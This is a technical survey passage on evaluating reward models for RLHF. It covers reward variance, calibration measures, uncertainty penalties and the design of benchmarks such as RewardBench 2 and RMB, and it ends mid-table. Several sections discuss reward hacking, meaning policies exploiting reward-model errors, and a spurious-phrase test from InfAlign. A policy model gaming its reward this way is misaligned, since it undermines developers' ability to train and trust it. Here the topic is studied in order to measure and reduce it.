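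Razin and colleagues' GRPO experiments cover the four public reward models and three policies of about 1 billion parameters. They leave out the flattened model, which would directly test whether GRPO makes up for low variance in an accurate reward model. RM-Gemma-2B again had the largest gain in its own score with each policy. This doesn't prove that its variance made learning faster, because the same change in a policy produces a bigger rise on a more spread-out scale. The best reward model still varied with the policy. Of the four, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave the smallest gold gain for Pythia-1B (0.067) and the largest for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (0.159).

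### When responses should score the same

Reward variance includes every gap between scores, even gaps between equally good responses. The Ties part of RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues, tests for such gaps with 102 prompts that have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

The score combines two conditions. Every correct answer must score higher than every incorrect one, and the gap between the correct and incorrect answers must be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

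Suppose a reward model scores three correct answers, red, green and violet, at 5.0, 4.7 and 4.4, and a wrong answer, brown, at 3.0. The lowest-scoring correct answer is 1.4 above brown, and the correct answers differ by at most 0.6, so the model meets both conditions. A second reward model gives the same four answers 5.0, 3.6, 3.2 and 3.0. It also ranks every correct answer above brown, but the smallest lead is 0.2 and the correct answers differ by as much as 1.8, so it meets only the first condition.

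If a policy already named only these three correct colours, equally often, the second reward model would have ten times the variance of the first (0.60 against 0.06). All of that variance would be arbitrary, and training on it would push the policy towards always answering "red". For this policy, a reward variance of zero would be ideal.

The second condition compares gaps with each other, so it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, and they don't need to be normalised. This also means it can't detect a reward model whose scores are all too close together. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that a policy will keep its variety. With λ at 0.05, for example, the first reward model's lead of 0.3 for red over green would eventually make red about 400 times as likely as green.

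Ties scores can differ widely between models with similar overall scores. Malik and colleagues' own reward model based on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct averaged 76.1 on the whole benchmark and scored 88.3 on Ties. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a judge model, averaged 75.4 overall but scored 67.2 on Ties.

The Ties score correlated less well with the results of best-of-16 selection than scores on most other parts of the benchmark did. Malik and colleagues attribute this to their downstream tasks, none of which directly tests the skill that Ties measures. The selection method probably contributes too, since best-of-n succeeds whichever correct answer the reward model scores highest.

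## Is a better calibrated reward model safer to optimise?

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward margin of d gives a predicted probability of σ(d) that the higher-scoring response wins. A reward model is calibrated if higher-scoring responses win as often as predicted, for example about 90% of the time when the predicted probability is 90%.

Suppose a reward model scores 100 pairs, each with a margin of 2.2. The formula gives each ranking a 90% chance of being correct, but only 75 of the 100 rankings match the gold labels, so the model is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Dividing all its scores by 2 reduces the margins to 1.1, for which the formula gives 75%, matching the model's accuracy.

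Researchers call this correction temperature scaling and the divisor T the temperature. A T above 1 lowers the implied confidence and a T below 1 raises it. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fits T on 11,026 labeled pairs and measures calibration on 11,535 others, because fitting T on the test pairs would make the calibration look better than it is.

The formula applies to a margin, not a single score. Applying σ to a single score also gives a number between 0 and 1, but that number depends on the arbitrary zero point of the scores. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, applied σ to single scores from a strong reward model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. The results implied that 90% of the responses were correct, but only 47% were.

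### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram shows how well calibrated a reward model is. It sorts pairs into bins by implied probability, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and plots the share of correct rankings in each bin against the average implied probability. The points lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, includes an early plot of reward model accuracy against the difference in scores. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. Bai and colleagues took this as a reason to trust the scores in reinforcement learning, at least on responses like those in the training data.

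Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | share correct in bin b − average probability in bin b |

The Brier score and log loss don't need bins. If p is the probability that the reward model gave to the winning response, the Brier score is the average of (1 − p)² and the log loss is the average of −log p. Lower is better for both. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training minimises log loss, so it already favours calibrated probabilities on the training pairs.

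For the 100 pairs above, the results are:

| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Implied probability | 90% | 75% |
| ECE | 15 points | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.188 |
| Log loss | 0.655 | 0.562 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 75% | 75% |

An ECE of 0 doesn't mean that a reward model is informative. A second model could also rank 75 of the 100 pairs correctly, but assign a probability of 100% to its ranking on 50 pairs, all of which it ranks correctly, and 50% on the rest, where it guesses. Its ECE would be 0, the same as the first model's after scaling. Its Brier score would be 0.125, much better than the first model's 0.188, because its probabilities separate the reliable rankings from the guesses.

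*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses a standard formula, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, that splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the success rate varies between bins, and uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate. The sum is 0.0225 − 0 + 0.1875 = 0.21 for the first model before scaling and 0 − 0.0625 + 0.1875 = 0.125 for the second. Temperature scaling can lower the reliability term, but it can't help a reward model distinguish its doubtful rankings from the rest.

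Even a model that always predicts the average success rate has an ECE of 0. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore report ECE but use the Brier score and log loss to decide which reward is better.

### A perfect ranking with poor calibration

In the running example, M1's scores for neighbouring responses differ by 0.01, which implies a probability of just over 50% that the higher-scored response wins. Even for A and E, which are furthest apart, the probability is only 51%. M1 ranks every pair correctly, so it is underconfident by almost 50 percentage points. The table below groups all ten pairs into bins 10 percentage points wide, on the assumption that the response with the higher gold score always wins.

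| | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, in points | 49.5 | 5.5 | 16.8 | 26.1 |
| Brier score | 0.245 | 0.080 | 0.202 | 0.343 |
| Log loss | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 1.17 |
| Gold score of best-of-5 choice | 9 | 7 | 9 | 2 |

M1 has the worst ECE but makes the best possible choice. M2 has the best value on all three calibration measures, but its choice is worse than M1's or M3's. Unlike the Ties score, the calibration measures depend on the scale of the scores.

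### Why rescaling can't change a ranking

Dividing every score by a positive number T keeps each pair of responses in the same order, because r(x, y)/T is greater than r(x, y′)/T exactly when r(x, y) is greater than r(x, y′). The same response therefore stays at the top of every list, and pairwise accuracy, best-of-k accuracy and the best-of-k curve do not change.

Dividing a reward model's scores by a temperature T changes the probabilities they imply but not their ranking. A margin of 2.2 implies 90% at T = 1, 52% at T = 25 and almost 100% at T = 0.1. Two reward models can therefore have identical best-of-n results and very different calibration, so you can't predict those results from calibration alone.

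M4 shows how little this correction may achieve. Its log loss keeps falling as T rises, because its correct and incorrect margins cancel out on average. At T = 1,000, M4's implied probability is about 50% for every pair. That low confidence is appropriate because M4 ranks the worst response first, but best-of-5 still returns that response.

The same argument applies to any strictly increasing function of the score. Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another, preserves the order as long as the multiplier is positive. Isotonic regression can create ties, because it fits a rising step function that may give a range of scores the same probability. If the top responses tie, the choice between them depends on how the software breaks ties.

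The proof assumes that the system always picks the candidate with the highest score. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) studies a softer rule that draws a candidate at random, favouring high scores more strongly as the temperature T falls. It finds that error is lowest at an intermediate temperature. If selection probabilities are proportional to e^(r/T), M4 would return E 64% of the time at T = 1 and about 20% at T = 1,000.

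### In reinforcement learning, temperature acts through the KL penalty

In the reinforcement learning objective, dividing the scores by T has the same effect on the optimal policy as multiplying the KL coefficient λ by T. Correcting an overconfident reward model with T = 2 therefore has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty.

This can make training safer. With λ at 0.05, unlimited training on M4 lowers the average gold score from 5.6 to 2.0. Dividing M4's scores by 1,000 is equivalent to raising λ to 50, and the average then stays at about 5.6. But a developer could get the same protection by raising λ instead. An experiment that compared raw and rescaled scores at a single λ would mostly test the KL penalty.

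The effect largely disappears in standard GRPO, where the division by the standard deviation cancels the temperature.

A single temperature also can't correct both an overconfident data source and an underconfident one at once, as *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) points out. Suppose we add 300 pairs with a margin of 0.4, which implies a 60% probability, and 60% of them are ranked correctly. Across all 400 pairs, the ECE is about 4 points. Dividing the margins by 2 corrects the original 100 pairs but lowers the implied probability for the other 300 to 55%, so the ECE is still about 4 points.

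Using a different temperature for each kind of prompt would avoid this. It wouldn't change any best-of-n choice, because all the responses to one prompt would share a temperature. But in reinforcement learning, it would set a different effective KL penalty for each kind of prompt, which no single λ can reproduce. Calibration could help by weakening the reward on prompts where the reward model is often wrong.

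### Reliable on average, wrong at the top

A much stricter form of calibration would prevent best-of-k accuracy from falling as k grows. Suppose a judge model gives each response a probability of being correct and, for every prompt, a share p of the policy's responses given probability p are correct. Responses with higher scores are then correct more often, so picking the top-scoring response from a larger sample can't lower expected accuracy. It might not raise it either, since a judge can also meet this condition by giving every response to a prompt the same probability.

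ECE is a weak test of this condition because it weights each bin by the number of responses in it. If the highest-scoring 1% of responses have an implied probability of 95% but are correct only 15% of the time, this 80-point error adds just 0.8 points to the ECE. But best-of-64 sampling takes 47% of its choices from that 1%.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a calibration fitted on an earlier checkpoint may no longer hold later in training, because the distribution of rewards shifts as the policy improves. It also notes that the same score can mean different things for a coding question and a creative writing prompt.

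Agnihotri and Kapoor found that calibrating a judge model on one subject can improve or worsen its calibration on others. They fitted Platt scaling on mathematics answers for two judges and applied it to four other subjects. One judge's ECE fell on all four, while the other's rose on all four, including from 0.199 to 0.300 on instruction following. Even the judge whose ECE fell was right on only 74% of the programming answers that it originally scored above 0.9.

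### Calibration on RewardBench 2

Most items in RewardBench 2 have four responses, so a calibration test needs a probability for each one. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists:

P(response i is best) = e^(rᵢ) / ( e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄) )

Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The appendix omits the exponentials from this formula, but they are necessary because raw scores can be negative.

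Thies and colleagues computed the ECE for the leaderboard's Bradley-Terry reward models by sorting the four probabilities from every prompt into ten bins. They left out the Ties part and two reward models trained with a different method, because neither fits the formula.

Well-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate. The ranking by ECE correlated most strongly, though not perfectly, with the overall leaderboard ranking. Among the individual parts, the correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence tracks correctness less closely in mathematics because a small error can make an answer completely wrong.

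Part of the overall correlation may come from how ECE is calculated. If a reward model's scores are so far apart that it always gives its top choice a probability of nearly 100%, its ECE is (1 − a)/2, where a is its accuracy. An accuracy of 76% gives an ECE of 0.12 and an accuracy of 90% gives 0.05, so ranking such models by ECE is the same as ranking them by accuracy.

If the scores are very close together, the measure fails in the other direction. Every response gets a probability of about 25%, and exactly one in four is correct, so the ECE is about 0. A reward model would look perfectly calibrated whether it always put the correct response first by 0.01 or last by 0.01. Computing the ECE from only the top choice's probability would distinguish the two.

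Thies and colleagues leave the effect of calibration on trained language models to future work. Frick and colleagues also include a Brier score in their benchmark, but they compute it against a ranking of whole language models.

### Decisions that depend on the scale

Calibration can change which response scores highest when a system adds scores from different reward models. Suppose a helpfulness model scores y₁ 2.2 higher than y₂, and a safety model scores y₂ 1.5 higher than y₁. The total is then higher for y₁. If the helpfulness model is overconfident and its margin should be only 1.1, correcting it makes the total higher for y₂. Rescaling the total by a positive constant would not change the ranking.

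A threshold for abstaining also depends on the scale. A developer might accept a reward model's ranking only when the implied probability is at least 90% and send the other pairs to a person. In the opening example, all 100 pairs would pass before calibration, including the 25 mistakes, and none would pass afterwards. A rule that sends the least certain tenth of pairs to a person would select the same pairs before and after calibration, because a single temperature doesn't change their order of confidence.

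Calibrated probabilities can also represent disagreement among annotators. If 60% of people prefer y₁ to y₂, a calibrated model gives y₁ a reward 0.41 higher. Best-of-n would still choose y₁ over y₂ every time. With reinforcement learning, if the initial policy writes both responses equally often, the optimal policy preserves the 60 to 40 split only when λ is 1. At λ = 0.05, it writes y₁ over 3,000 times as often as y₂.

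### Penalising scores that may be wrong

A probability of 50% may mean that people disagree, or that the reward model has no basis for choosing. To guard against the second case, some methods estimate how uncertain each score is and subtract a penalty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-n sampling by choosing the response with the highest value of

r(x, y) − c · u(x, y)

where u is the estimated uncertainty and c sets the size of the penalty. Since u differs between responses, this can change the ranking, which a temperature can't do.

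The disagreement among several reward models can serve as the uncertainty estimate u. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If the five models gave response E scores of 9, 8, 5, 2 and 1, the mean would be 5 and the variance 10. With a multiplier of 0.5, E's final score would be 0, so it would no longer beat a response that all five models scored near 4.

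A larger reward model supplied the gold reward, and in one version of the experiment a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With these noisy labels, best-of-n using the mean overoptimised, but neither of the more cautious rules did, even with 12,500 samples. All three ensembles ended with higher gold scores than a single reward model, by up to about 75% with noisy labels and 30% with clean ones. In PPO with noisy labels, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which greatly reduced performance, while the cautious rules needed a penalty of only 0.01.

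These results support using disagreement as a warning. They don't show that better calibrated probabilities would have the same effect, because the method only requires the models to disagree more about responses they overrate.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to give an interval as well as a score. They calibrate the intervals so that at least 90% of them should contain the gold score. GRPO then multiplies each response's advantage by

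signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

where a wider interval means a larger noise variance. With a signal variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.25 gives a weight of 0.8 and a noise variance of 9 gives 0.1.

Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that their method reduces reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors, but their experiments don't test this. The experiments measure how well the method's scores predict gold scores on the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals. On UltraFeedback, the method explained 79.4% of the variance in gold scores, against 77.0% for the best alternative. Pan and colleagues leave broader tests with online training to future work.

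In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) trains policies and reduces the reward when the members of an ensemble disagree or when annotators do. This cut reward hacking incidents by up to 93.6%. The policies performed simple decision and simulated control tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models.

### Other things that researchers call calibration

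"Reward calibration" can also mean removing a bias towards length or style. Suppose a reward model's score rises by 0.5 for every 100 extra words when quality is unchanged. Subtracting 0.5 per 100 words would remove the advantage of long answers and could change which response wins. The corrected margins might still imply a 90% chance of being right where the model is right 75% of the time, so the model would still be overconfident.

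A reward model's calibration is separate from how confident a response sounds. According to *Calibrating the Evaluator* (2026), Leng and colleagues found in 2024 that reward models used with PPO favour responses that express high confidence, and they proposed changes to correct this. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses "calibration samples" to mean a small set of responses with gold scores. Its method uses them to choose weights for combining several models, aiming to raise the gold reward rather than produce accurate probabilities.

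*InfAlign* (2024) reports that "calibrated" reward models are more resistant to reward hacking. The paper tested this by adding a fixed phrase, such as "Sure", to the preferred responses in the training data and to the rejected responses in the test data. The calibrated models were more accurate on this test than the uncalibrated ones. Temperature scaling can't explain the result, because it never changes pairwise accuracy.

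### Training with a better calibrated judge

Agnihotri and Kapoor's main experiment, which compares two judge models, comes closest to a direct test. They work at FuturixAI, which built one of the judges. Both judges use the same 27-billion-parameter language model and the same prompt to estimate the probability that a mathematics answer is correct. One takes the probability from the ordinary next-word prediction, and the other from an extra output trained for making decisions. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied Platt scaling to both judges using the same 1,024 labeled answers from other models, then kept the fitted parameters fixed.

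Each judge provided the rewards for training a copy of Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps. Training used a form of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the scale of the rewards affected training. Other copies learned from the answer key or from random rewards. The ECE and ROC area in the table were measured on answers the copies wrote during training, and the accuracy on 500 separate problems.

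| Reward | ECE | ROC area | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | – | 72.8% |
| Judge using next-word prediction | 0.141 | 0.943 | 75.5% |
| Judge using the decision output | 0.074 | 0.956 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | – | 76.9% |

The policy trained with the judge that had half the ECE was 1.3 points more accurate, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.5 to 3.1, and each reward had only one training run. The better calibrated judge also ranked answers better, so even a clear gain wouldn't have shown that calibration caused it.

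There was also little overoptimisation in the experiment for calibration to prevent. Both judges' mean rewards underestimated the policy's true accuracy, by 4 to 6 points for the decision output and by 9 to 13 points for the other judge. In 57% of the groups, the eight answers were all right or all wrong, so neither judge could provide much useful guidance.

In a separate run on 1,758 problems that the policy usually failed, the decision output became overconfident, giving answers an average probability of 28% when only 17% were correct. The trained policy scored 74.1% on the 500 test problems, against 75.3% for one trained on the answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the difference to overconfidence, but it could be due to chance. It could also reflect the reward's design, which deliberately gave wrong answers credit for the steps before their first error. Correct answers received an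 average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a gap about a third as large as the answer key's, and a smaller gap slows this form of GRPO. The judge accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout the run, so overconfidence did not lead to visible overoptimisation within its 50 steps.

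## Why have benchmarks moved away from simple pairs?

Before 2024, developers usually tested reward models on preference pairs held out from earlier RLHF projects, where disagreement among annotators limits accuracy to 60–70%. *RewardBench*, released by the Allen Institute for AI on 20 March 2024, kept the pair format but used pairs with a checkable reason for preferring one response, such as a bug in the other's code. A good reward model could therefore, in principle, get every pair right.

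Four more benchmarks appeared in October 2024, and all but RM-Bench went beyond simple pairs. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardMATH, in which a reward model must score one correct solution above nine wrong ones. RMB, by Zhou and colleagues, has both pairs and lists with one winner and at least two losers. Preference Proxy Evaluations, by Frick and colleagues, combines pairs that people voted on with prompts that each have 32 sampled responses and a checkable answer.

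RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, followed in June 2025 and appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference. The conference website seems to list it under the title *RewardEval*.

| Benchmark | Responses per prompt | Score from guessing | Source of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 1 chosen, 1 rejected | 50% | Mostly existing tests |
| RewardMATH | 1 correct, 9 wrong | 10% | MATH500, an existing test |
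| RMB | Pairs, and lists of 1 winner and 2 or more losers | 50% on pairs, at most 33% on lists | Conversations with real users |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | Pairs, and 32 samples from one policy | 50% on pairs, varies on samples | Chatbot Arena and five existing tests |
| RewardBench 2 | 1 right, 3 wrong (more in Ties) | 25% outside Ties | About 70% unreleased user prompts |

### Scores near the ceiling

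Parts of RewardBench were nearly saturated from the start. In the leaderboard published with *RewardBench*, the eleven top-ranked open models all scored between 96.6% and 99.4% on the ordinary chat pairs. With 358 pairs, a score of 97% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so chance could explain many of the differences between these models' scores.

Many of these pairs were designed to be easy. One subset pairs responses from GPT-4 Turbo with responses from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, and another pairs responses rated 10 with responses rated 1. The same eleven models still differed on the harder chat pairs, where they scored between 50.7% and 76.8%.

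Scores on other parts rose later, and a benchmark catalogue from Stanford's AIMS lab now lists *RewardBench* as saturated. It lists RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, as not saturated, with results for 188 models.

When scores crowd near the top of a benchmark, that is a reason to find harder items, but those items can still be pairs rather than longer lists of responses. RM-Bench has only pairs, and the best average score on it in 2024 was 70%.

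### Half marks for guessing

A reward model that scores responses at random gets 50% on pairs, which leaves only half the scale for measuring skill. Suppose a reward model recognises the right response on half the prompts and guesses on the rest:

| Responses per prompt | Score from guessing alone | This model's score | Share of its successes due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 33% |
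| 4 | 25% | 62.5% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 9% |

The longer list gives a score closer to 50%, the share of cases this model judges correctly without guessing. Real reward models' judgments don't divide so neatly into reliable ones and guesses.

Judge models write out their reasons, so they provide some evidence about right answers reached by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) examined judgements on pairs from HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. Judges often named the right winner but gave a flawed critique. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller judge model with 7 billion parameters. When models solved mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare. The paper attributes this to the many possible answers a mathematics problem has, which mean that bad reasoning seldom leads to the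 right one. The experiment didn't include lists of four or ten responses, so it supports using them only by analogy.

A lower chance level also makes weak results easier to interpret. On 160 pairs, a reward model has to score about 8 points above 50% before the result is unlikely to be guessing, which is 16% of the way from chance to a perfect score. On 160 lists of four, it has to score about 7 points above 25%, which is 9% of the way.

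### One wrong answer may be an easy one

In RewardBench's 447 mathematics pairs, a person wrote the correct solution and GPT-4 wrote the wrong one. Kim and colleagues object that people often skip steps that a language model would write out, so a reward model may be able to tell the two solutions apart without checking any mathematics. *AceMath* (2024), a paper on language models for mathematics, suggests that this difference in style may partly explain why accuracy on these pairs passed 95%.

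Kim and colleagues also cite findings that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, the dataset behind these pairs, are wrong. If 20% of the pairs were mislabeled too, a reward model that judged only correctness would score about 80%, and a score of 95% would be a warning sign. But PRM800K labels the individual steps of a solution, so the error rate for complete solutions may be much lower.

For RewardMATH, GPT-4 rewrote each human solution to look more like the machine-written ones. The nine wrong solutions to each problem come from a pool of 14 models, according to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025). A reward model passes a problem only if it gives the correct solution the highest score. Because this test is strict, the benchmark also reports the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for each correct solution ranked first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Random scoring would give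 a mean reciprocal rank of 0.29.

*AceMath* notes that most reward models scored around 30% or less on RewardMATH. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b had been one of the top models on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, and Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward had come last, but Beaver ranked higher of the two on RewardMATH. Internlm2-7b-reward did best on RewardMATH.

Most judge models outside the GPT-4 family scored close to zero, well below the 10% expected from random scoring. They rated each solution separately and often gave all ten the same rating, which counted as a failure. Their results therefore reflect the rule for ties as well as their skill at math.

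Adding more wrong solutions doesn't by itself remove a shortcut. If the right solution is the only short one, it stands out from nine wrong solutions as clearly as from one. Varied wrong solutions help, because a single cue is then less likely to separate the right solution from all of them. RewardMATH may still contain such a cue, since GPT-4 rewrote every correct solution while many models wrote the wrong ones.

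Researchers can also expose shortcuts by altering the pairs. Liu, Yao and colleagues did this in RM-Bench by giving both responses the same range of styles. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) changed the inputs in ways that preserve their meaning or the correct ranking. They report that even minor changes greatly reduced the accuracy of leading reward models, sometimes to well below chance, and conclude that recent gains on standard benchmarks may partly be overfitting.

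### Reused prompts

RewardBench takes its prompts from tests developers already use for language models, including AlpacaEval, MT Bench and HumanEvalPack. Preference Proxy Evaluations also takes its correctness prompts from existing tests, which Gui and colleagues list as MATH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MBPP+ and IFEval.

Reusing prompts can inflate a reward model's score, because the model may have seen those prompts or similar pairs during training. It can also make a benchmark look more predictive than it is. If the benchmark and the test of the resulting policy both use MATH problems, a strong correlation between their scores may not hold on new problems. Malik and colleagues argue that anyone who claims such a correlation without using new prompts has to rule out contamination.

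RewardBench 2 reports that its scores agreed less closely with RewardBench scores for other developers' reward models than for the models trained for the paper. The paper suggests this may be because developers had tuned their models to the original RewardBench. But the paper's own models all came from one training set-up, which could also have made their scores agree more closely.

New prompts would help with pairs as much as with lists. The protection they offer also fades, because RewardBench 2 has been public since 2025 and developers can train on its prompts or tune their models to it.

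### Selection and training involve more than two responses

Reward models can be used to score more than two responses at a time. Best-of-16 sampling compares 16, and GRPO scores a whole group from the current policy. Zhou and colleagues argue that a reward model is meant to reward high-quality responses, and that a choice between two doesn't test this directly. They modelled the lists of responses in their benchmark, RMB, on best-of-n sampling.

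The curated lists in RMB and RewardBench 2 resemble best-of-n only in the number of candidates. The 32 samples in Preference Proxy Evaluations are closer to real use because they all come from one policy, although a developer may want to improve a different one.

The change from pairs to lists matters less for reinforcement learning, because accuracy doesn't depend on the size of score gaps in either format. Of the benchmarks in the table, only RewardBench 2 takes the gaps into account, in its Ties part.

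### Building RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues started with about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865. About 70% are previously unreleased questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The safety prompts come from an existing dataset, and the researchers wrote the Ties prompts with help from AI models. They checked that none of the prompts overlapped with twenty widely used tests of language models.

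The six domains needed different methods to establish which response was right. The last column gives the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge model with the highest average in the paper.

| Domain | Prompts | How the builders established the right response | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models had to agree | 65.7 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked the added instruction | 55.3 |
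| Mathematics | 183 | A majority vote among sampled answers, then a person checked every item | 81.1 |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied written criteria, and people checked half the items | 90.9 |
| Focus | 495 | The wrong responses answer an altered version of the prompt | 86.7 |
| Ties | 102 | People checked the items by hand | 83.4 |

For prompts with precise instructions, all four responses come from the same language model. Otherwise, a poor response that followed the instruction might be compared with an excellent one that didn't, and it wouldn't be clear which should score higher. The researchers also dropped instructions that made good writing almost impossible, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

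The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the top score in mid-2025, at 77.2, but the comparison doesn't include newer reward models such as Skywork-Reward-V2, so this may not be the current record.

Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version. ArmoRM, which led the original leaderboard with 89.0, got 66.5. The new format alone could account for much of the drop. Under the normal model used earlier for best-of-k accuracy, a reward model that orders 89% of pairs correctly picks the right response out of four about 76% of the time. The format change would then explain 13 of the 22.5 points ArmoRM lost, leaving about 10 for harder prompts and other changes. This estimate is rough, because the two scores average over different domains and the Ties domain has its own scoring rule.

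### Do lists separate reward models better?

Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models on both pairs and lists, and scores varied more on the lists. The standard deviations below are across models, in percentage points, and the averages come from their leaderboard.

| | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, pairs | 75% | 7.6 | 10,067 |
| Helpfulness, lists | 57% | 12.1 | 2,109 |
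| Harmlessness, pairs | 69% | 6.9 | 7,064 |
| Harmlessness, lists | 51% | 13.2 | 1,677 |

RMB concludes that lists differentiate better between models than pairs do. This is true per item. After allowing for random error in each result, one list separates the models about as well as two pairs for helpfulness and three for harmlessness. But each list contains at least two comparisons and requires at least three labelled responses, so its advantage over an equal amount of pairwise data is smaller than the standard deviations suggest. RMB also has more than four times as many pairs as lists, so the full set of pairs might separate the models just as well. However, many pairs share responses, so they provide less independent evidence than their number implies.

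Pairs and lists ranked the models similarly on helpfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but less similarly on harmlessness, where the correlation was 0.65. Two Skywork critic models have exactly the same harmlessness score on lists as on pairs, 61.4% for one and 57.8% for the other. Zhou and colleagues see this as a sign of the models' potential, but lists are much harder than pairs, so the identical scores could also be a copying error. If so, the true agreement between the formats may be different.

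A wide spread of scores or a low chance level doesn't make a benchmark more predictive. If the shortest of four responses were marked correct on every prompt, guessing would score 25%, and scores would range widely between reward models that like short responses and those that like long ones. The ranking would still be a poor guide to which reward model selects better answers. Wrong labels can also make a benchmark harder while making it worse.

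### What longer lists cost

Every extra response needs a label, and each label can be wrong. If 3% of responses had the wrong label, independently of each other, about 6% of pairs would contain at least one error, compared with 11% of lists of four and 26% of lists of ten. A correct response labeled as wrong is especially harmful, because a reward model is then penalized for choosing a good answer.

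Checking the labels therefore takes up much of the work. For factuality, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o label the responses, then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick the most accurate response in each set of four. They discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed. This removes many doubtful labels, but it may also remove difficult items that one model got right.

RMB uses GPT-4 to score every response from 1 to 5. In a sample of 200 pairs, people agreed with the resulting order 75% of the time for helpfulness and 78% for harmlessness. Human annotators agreed with each other 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness, so some of the disagreement about helpfulness is probably a matter of taste. A list combines several such judgements, so these disagreements have more chances to affect the result.

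Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that, with a fixed budget, adding responses per prompt worked better than adding prompts. But checking responses is expensive, so benchmarks often have small subsets. RewardBench 2 has only 160 precise-instruction prompts, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points at 40% accuracy. Of the 25 models in the RewardBench 2 paper's main comparison, 21 score between 35% and 45% on this subset, so their order is largely uncertain.

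The overall score is steadier, with a standard error of roughly 1.2 points, but the top eight models are within 2 points of each other. The small domains contribute much of the error because all domains have equal weight, which makes one precise-instruction prompt count about three times as much as one factuality prompt.

Judge models also have no simple way to score a list. In RMB, moving from pairs to lists lowered their accuracy on harmlessness by 22 points, compared with 16 for scalar reward models. The wording of the instructions also affects their accuracy. Asking Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the helpfulness lists from 36.5% to 46.9%, while a longer set of criteria lowered Mistral-Large's from 67.8% to 62.9%.

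### Where pairs remain

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 still use pairs, often because of what they measure. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can follow one user's preferences, and *TASTE* (2026) tests judgements of graphic design. Both tasks may have no single correct response, but people can still say which of two they prefer. Votes from Chatbot Arena also come as pairs, so using them to build a benchmark with longer lists of responses would require new judgements.

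Pairs also suit experiments that change one thing at a time. In reWordBench, Wu and colleagues can compare a reward model's choice before and after rewording an input. With ten responses, several scores might change at once, which would make it harder to tell which one caused the error.

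## How well do these metrics predict the policy that results?

Most of the evidence on how well metrics predict downstream performance comes from four papers.

| | Reward models | Use | Measure of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* | 10, trained on labels with different amounts of noise | Best-of-1,280 and PPO | Gold reward from another reward model |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 public ones | DPO | Human votes |
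| Malik and colleagues | 113 for best-of-16, 17 for PPO | Best-of-16 and PPO | Seven and nine standard tests |
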